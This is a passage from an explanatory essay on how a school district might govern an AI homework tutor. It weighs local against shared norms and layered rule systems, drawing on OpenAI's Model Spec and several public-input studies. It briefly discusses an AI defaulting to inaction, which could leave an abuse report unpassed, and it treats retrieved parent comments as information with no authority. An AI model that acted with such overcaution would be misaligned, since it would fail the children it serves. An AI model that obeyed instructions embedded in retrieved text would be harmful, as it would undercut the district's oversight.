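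| Give only hints on homework that counts towards a grade | One rule for all | Grades are hard to compare if children had different help |
| Alert a trained member of staff if a child says someone is hurting them | One rule for all | The child needs this protection however the parents voted |

Whether each group of parents can have its own rule depends on who the rule affects, not on how strongly parents disagree. Parents are split 700 to 300 on worked solutions, but each group can have its own setting for practice. Although nearly all of them want the tutor to contact the teacher, they can't settle that rule alone, because it takes up the teacher's time. In a class of 30, one five-minute message per child would take the teacher two and a half hours a week.

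A rule can also move from one case to another. Suppose the teacher uses practice homework to decide whether the class is ready for a new topic. Of the 21 children in group A, 12 get the fractions wrong. The nine in group B hand in perfect work because the tutor showed them how to do it. The teacher sees 12 children struggling, but if group B finds fractions as hard as group A does, the true number is about 17. Worked solutions now affect the whole class, because the teacher may move on too soon. The district could fix this with a shared rule that the tutor must mark any homework on which it showed a solution. Each group could then keep its own rule about worked solutions.

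### The argument for many local norms

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) make the most developed case for letting communities set their own rules. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, but they were giving their own opinions in the paper, *Societal and technological progress*. They reject what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the idea that rational people with enough time and information would eventually agree on a single ethics. They treat moral disagreement as permanent. In their view, courts, legislatures, conventions and habits of compromise hold a society together, without requiring people to share values.

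They draw four design principles from this. An AI system needs plenty of information about the setting it works in. Communities should be able to shape the norms of the systems they use, within limits set by the wider society. Systems should keep adapting to feedback. Many parties, from users and app developers to platforms and regulators, should share authority over these systems (polycentric governance).

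One practical argument for separate agents is that a developer who doesn't know where a model will be used has to choose defaults for the strictest setting, which makes the model bland everywhere. Leibo and colleagues compare an assistant for corporate technical support with one that helps write comedy. A mildly offensive joke might be fine from the comedy assistant but unacceptable from the support assistant. They argue that one system serving both would do each job worse than a specialised system with the same abilities. Similarly, a developer building a tutor for every school in a country can't assume that a teacher will read its messages or that anyone at home can help. The district can make those assumptions for its own tutor because the parents have given it that information.

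The other part is the power one body would have if it wrote the norms for every AI system. It would be deciding contested moral questions for everyone, and Leibo and colleagues think that trying to build in a single correct set of values risks becoming coercive. Local rules would also let the tutor satisfy more parents, since two settings for ungraded practice could satisfy all 1,000, while one rule would satisfy 700 at most.

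This is an argument from philosophy and social science, without an experiment comparing separate agents with a shared one. One of its premises also makes the sorting in the table less certain. Leibo and colleagues think people generally can't tell which of their community's rules are essential for cooperation and which are arbitrary, because people punish breaches of both. The district could therefore class a rule as harmless and later discover that other people relied on it, as the teacher relied on practice homework. That is a good reason to try a new group setting in a few classes first and ask the teachers what changed.

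They also don't claim that local norms affect only the communities that hold them. A religious baker may refuse to make a cake for a same-sex wedding, and environmental groups lobby for regulations that bind companies with other priorities. They think institutions should find ways to manage claims like these instead of simply rejecting them. So even the strongest case for local norms depends on some shared procedure for handling conflicts between communities.

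### What separate agents could cost

Sharing one tutor gives parents who disagree about homework a common interest in making it work. If it explains fractions badly, every parent has a reason to complain. If group B has its own tutor with the same fault, its 300 parents have to get it fixed without the other 700, who may never notice the problem. Children also lose out if they can't compare notes with classmates because their tutors taught them different methods.

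Separate agents might also deepen the divisions they were built around. In the simulations by Törnberg and colleagues, described earlier, models trained on feedback from politically opposed audiences began to give different answers, which supports one step of this argument. But the researchers did not measure whether real people became more hostile to the other side or heard less from it. Different answers might not affect people who rarely ask a model about politics. In the Collective Intelligence Project's trials, many of the people who had helped write a community's constitution hardly used the resulting chatbot. A tutor that children have to use every evening would have more opportunity to influence a family.

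The district could test the effect on people directly by randomly dividing the parents who volunteer into two halves. Every parent would get a tutor adapted to their own group. When parents ask why the tutor works as it does, one half would hear only their own group's reasons and the other half would hear both groups' reasons. After a term, the district would ask all the volunteers to estimate what the other group wants and rate how reasonable it is. Lower ratings from the parents who heard only their own group's reasons would be evidence that one-sided explanations increase division. A change in parents' own views on homework would not be evidence of this, since they might have seen what worked for their child.

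Protection may also become uneven, because some groups have more time and expertise than others to write rules. Suppose 50 districts each write their own rule for how an AI tutor responds when a child reports abuse, and each has a 2% chance of getting it seriously wrong. The chance that at least one district has a bad rule is then 64%. A shared rule written with the same care has only a 2% chance of being bad, but a mistake in it would affect all 50 districts. The average number of districts with a bad rule is one in both cases. The shared rule is better only if the districts use it to pool their testing. If that cut the chance of a mistake to 0.5%, the average would fall to a quarter of a district. Separate rules can also make mistakes easier to notice, since a district whose tutor reports far fewer cases than those in the other 49 might realise that something is wrong.

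Responsibility can be harder to divide than the rules. Suppose the tutor shows a child the full solution to a graded assignment. The model's developer trained it to follow instructions, the supplier left graded work out of its prompt, group B voted for solutions without being told that some homework is graded, and the child's mother switched on "full solutions". The district could prevent much of the resulting blame-shifting by naming an owner for every rule and logging which rule produced each reply.

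### Fixed limits, defaults and settings

A layered system lets groups differ on some matters while everyone shares rules on others. For the tutor, it might look like this:

| Layer | Who decides | Example | Who can change it for one child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limits | Lawmakers, the model's developer and the school board | Alert staff if a child reports abuse; give only hints on graded homework | Nobody |
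| Common defaults | The school board, after consulting all parents | Give only hints on practice | The child's group or parent |
| Group settings | The group's members, by vote | Show a worked solution once the child is stuck | The parent |
| Individual settings | The parent, and the child on minor matters | Explain in Somali; give only hints this week | The parent or child |

Lower-level settings can replace a default but not a limit. Suppose a mother in group B has asked that her son get only hints until Friday's exam, and he gets stuck on a practice sum, where no fixed limit applies. The board's default is hints, group B's setting replaces that with a worked solution, and the mother's setting changes it back to hints. The next week, her setting has expired and he gets the worked solution. If the sum counts towards his grade, a fixed limit applies and he gets only hints in either week,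 whatever his mother or the group has chosen.

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues proposed a similar arrangement for individual users in *Personalisation within Bounds* (2023). National or international authorities would set the outer restrictions, organisations would add their own, and users could personalise a model within those limits. Kirk and colleagues wanted people to benefit from personalised models without technology companies defining contested values for everyone. A group's settings would be an extra layer between the organisation's restrictions and the user's choices.

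The weakness of any such scheme is that somebody has to decide what goes in the top layer. A board that made everything a fixed limit would be back to one tutor for everyone, but it needs some fixed limits to protect against fragmentation.

### The layers in OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI already uses layered rules in its Model Spec, a public document describing how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the current version on 29 October 2026. This version is reorganised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both.

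The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) ranks instructions at five levels of authority. Root rules come first, and nobody can override them in a conversation. System rules, which only OpenAI can supply, come next, followed by developer instructions, user instructions and guidelines. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the newest version with its predecessor and judged the two similar in philosophy and practice.

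The lower levels differ in how easily someone can change them. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a model can adjust guidelines, such as those on tone, based on hints in the conversation. Changing a user-level default, such as objectivity, takes an explicit instruction, so that the change is visible. The newest version of the Model Spec keeps this distinction. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that style should adapt to a person's language and culture. Users or developers can also ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't assume they want one based on what it thinks they'd like to hear.

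This distinction would help the district. The tutor could shorten its explanations when a child seems tired, but it shouldn't switch to worked solutions because a child sounds like those in group B. The rule against inferring a perspective also removes one cause of sycophancy. People could still openly request a slanted answer, so the board might add its own rule that no group can have the tutor accept wrong answers.

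None of the levels of authority is set aside for a group. If the district builds its tutor on OpenAI's models, the district is the developer, and the group summary goes into the developer's instructions, which outrank anything a child types. That would help with the child who claims her mother has approved a shortcut. But a mother's real preference also has no special rank unless the district's software adds her setting to the developer's instructions.

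The authority of parents' words also depends on how the district supplies them. In the 2025 version, quoted text and search tool results have no authority by default. If the tutor retrieves a parent's comment such as "just show them the answer", the model should treat it as information, not as an instruction. The district would have to state in its own instructions how much weight such comments carry.

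OpenAI gives developers wide freedom partly because it expects those who impose overly restrictive rules to lose customers in an open market. But a child can't switch to another AI tutor if her school has chosen the one she uses. OpenAI also promises that personalisation in its own consumer products, such as ChatGPT, will never override anything above the guideline level, but it only encourages outside developers to follow the same principle. A school therefore has to make its own promises.

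Some of these concern age. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) added principles for users aged 13 to 17, so the district should write separate limits for a ten-year-old.

The district shouldn't rely on the model alone to enforce these limits. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports OpenAI's statement that its current models don't yet fully follow the updated guidelines. For the most serious limits, the district could use separate software, such as a program that checks every conversation for reports of abuse and alerts staff even if the tutor fails to.

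### Public input on the shared layers

OpenAI has also asked members of the public what its shared defaults should be. In *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people ranked replies to sensitive requests, in a setup similar to the one for the CoVal rubrics described earlier. GPT-5 Thinking then ranked the same replies according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time on average. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

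Participants never reviewed the Model Spec, so the 80% doesn't measure how many people approve of it. The model that applied the document had also already been trained on data about human preferences, which could bring its rankings closer to people's. OpenAI acknowledges this and notes that a different model might interpret the same sentence differently. The sample was also small for a product used around the world. About a third of the participants lived in the US, and all had to read English.

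An average can hide a divided public here as well. Agreement would be 80% if everyone disagreed with the ranking on one request in five, or if a fifth of the people disagreed every time and the rest never did. OpenAI could improve the defaults in the first case by fixing particular answers, but in the second, no single set of defaults would suit both groups.

The researchers tried two methods of turning the disagreements into proposals. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns of disagreement, suggested new wording and checked whether that wording brought the rankings closer to people's. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. Only the researcher noticed that people wanted the model to pick up indirect signs of suicidal intent. But reading every response by hand won't scale to many more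 participants. The team didn't show participants the final proposals, so it couldn't confirm that it had understood their views.

OpenAI then chose which proposals to accept. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a secondary account, the company clarified that models may write political content for a broad or unspecified audience. Allowing more political content tailored to particular people had substantial support among participants, but OpenAI refused because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. It also postponed a change that would allow erotica for consenting adults.

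The refusal on political content shows a general problem with setting shared rules by a vote on examples. Each participant judged single replies. A person can reasonably see nothing wrong with one message tailored to one voter, even though a campaign that sends ten million of them does real damage. Preferences about individual cases may therefore not show that a matter needs one shared rule. But a company could use the same reasoning to overrule the public whenever it liked, because outsiders can't easily check a claim about risks at scale. A school board that overrules parents should at least publish the vote, its reason and the evidence that would change its mind.

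OpenAI suggests that future work could define multiple defaults, each reflecting a different set of values. This would suit the tutor's practice homework, where the district could offer a "hints" default and a "worked solutions" default. Parents should choose between them, because if software assigned each family a default from its postcode or home language, the district would again be guessing preferences from a label.

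### One policy with support across groups

Separate defaults aren't always necessary, because people who disagree in general may still accept the same rule. In *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023) developed policies for how AI assistants should handle three difficult topics and measured Americans' support for them.

For each topic, 250 to 300 people learned about the issue, then wrote their views on the Remesh platform and voted on one another's. Software estimated how the whole group would vote on every response. It selected the responses with the most support in whichever demographic group supported them least, and GPT-4 turned these into draft clauses. The organisers chose among the clauses, and experts such as doctors helped improve them. Another 250 to 300 people commented on the result. Finally, 1,000 people voted on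 the finished policy.

| Topic | Overall support | Support in the least supportive demographic group | Cost of recruiting participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 75% | 70% | $12,000 |
| Wars and conflicts | 81% | 75% | $9,651 |
| Vaccine information | 78% | 72% | $9,544 |

Each policy took about two weeks. The groups covered age, gender, religion, race, education and political party, and every policy had at least 72% support among Democrats, Republicans and independents. The vaccine result is the most striking, because the researchers chose that topic to test whether the process could handle political division. Under one clause, the assistant should trust medical journals over pharmaceutical companies when the two disagree.

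This is good evidence that a shared rule on a contested subject can win broad support in a country, but weaker evidence that no sizeable group objects. The researchers divided people by demographic traits, which wouldn't reveal a group of opponents spread evenly across those traits. Suppose the district's 700 parents in group A all support a rule and the 300 in group B all oppose it. If group B makes up 30% of every age, language and income group, support is 70% in each one, and the rule looks like common ground. But the rule's group-aware consensus score, which uses opinion groups, would be about 0.003. The 25% who didn't support the medical policy could be a group as united as group B.

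People also voted on a text, and nobody trained a model to follow it. Support for the clauses ranged from 63% to 95%, and they were closer to general guidelines than to instructions a developer could use directly. The share in favour of the policy rose after the final participants had read arguments for and against it and voted on each clause, so people who hadn't done this might be less supportive. The study didn't ask people to choose between the new policy and an existing one, so the figures show acceptance more than preference.

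Konya and colleagues list further limits. They tested the process only in the US, with people who could take part online. The organisers made many decisions that could bias the outcome, including which clauses to keep. Konya also works for Remesh, which gives him an interest in the result. Most importantly for the district, the process builds a policy from points of consensus and has no direct way to handle a question that must be decided without consensus.

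### When a group's rule harms someone

Many conflicts between a group and one of its members can be resolved without a shared decision. In group B, 60 of the 300 parents want only hints in the week before an exam. An individual setting gives them this without affecting the other 240. This approach suits only rules that still work when some people are exempt. If 60 parents could opt out of the limit on graded homework, grades would become less meaningful for the whole class.

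Some families can't agree on a setting. If a child's separated parents disagree about whether the tutor should give hints or worked solutions, it could follow the common default until both approve a change. Otherwise, the setting would depend on which parent logged in last.

Children are members of the group too, but they had no vote. Suppose parents vote for the tutor to send home a full transcript of every session, and a girl tells the tutor about a fight with a classmate called Sam. The rule now affects her privacy and Sam's, and Sam's parents belong to another group that never agreed to it.

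The district should first check whether the law or a fixed limit already settles the question. If not, it can look for a version of the rule that meets the parents' purpose with less harm. The parents probably want to know what their children find difficult, so the tutor could send home only the homework questions and mistakes, and pass any sign of danger to a trained member of staff. If people still disagree, the decision belongs to a body that answers to both sides, such as the school board, because Group B can't fairly judge its own dispute with Sam's family.

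The tutor also needs a rule to follow until the board meets. The best choice is usually the one the district can undo most easily, such as holding back a transcript, since the district can't take it back once it is sent. OpenAI similarly tells its models to favour reversible approaches when actions may have side effects. The 2025 Model Spec goes further and tells the model to default to inaction when two root rules conflict. That would be a dangerous general rule for a school, because a tutor that did nothing when privacy conflicted with child protection would fail to pass on a report of abuse.

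People outside a group need a say before its rules create work for them. The teachers who would receive 30 messages a week could offer to read one weekly list instead, which might take ten minutes. Parents would still know that someone had noticed their child's difficulties, but a child who got stuck on Monday might have to wait until Friday for help.

Sometimes outsiders demand a rule. Parents in group A might ask the board to ban worked solutions for everyone, even for practice. The board should ask them what harm the solutions do. If the harm is that the teacher can't tell who understands fractions, marking the assisted homework may be enough. If group A's parents just dislike how other families use the tutor, group B should keep its setting.

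One side will still lose some of these disputes. Leibo and colleagues note that people may accept a ruling they dislike if they think the process was valid, but they may also comply out of pressure or habit while still disagreeing. The board therefore can't treat a lack of complaints as consent. It could set a date to review each disputed rule and ask the parents who lost whether the rule has caused the problems they predicted.
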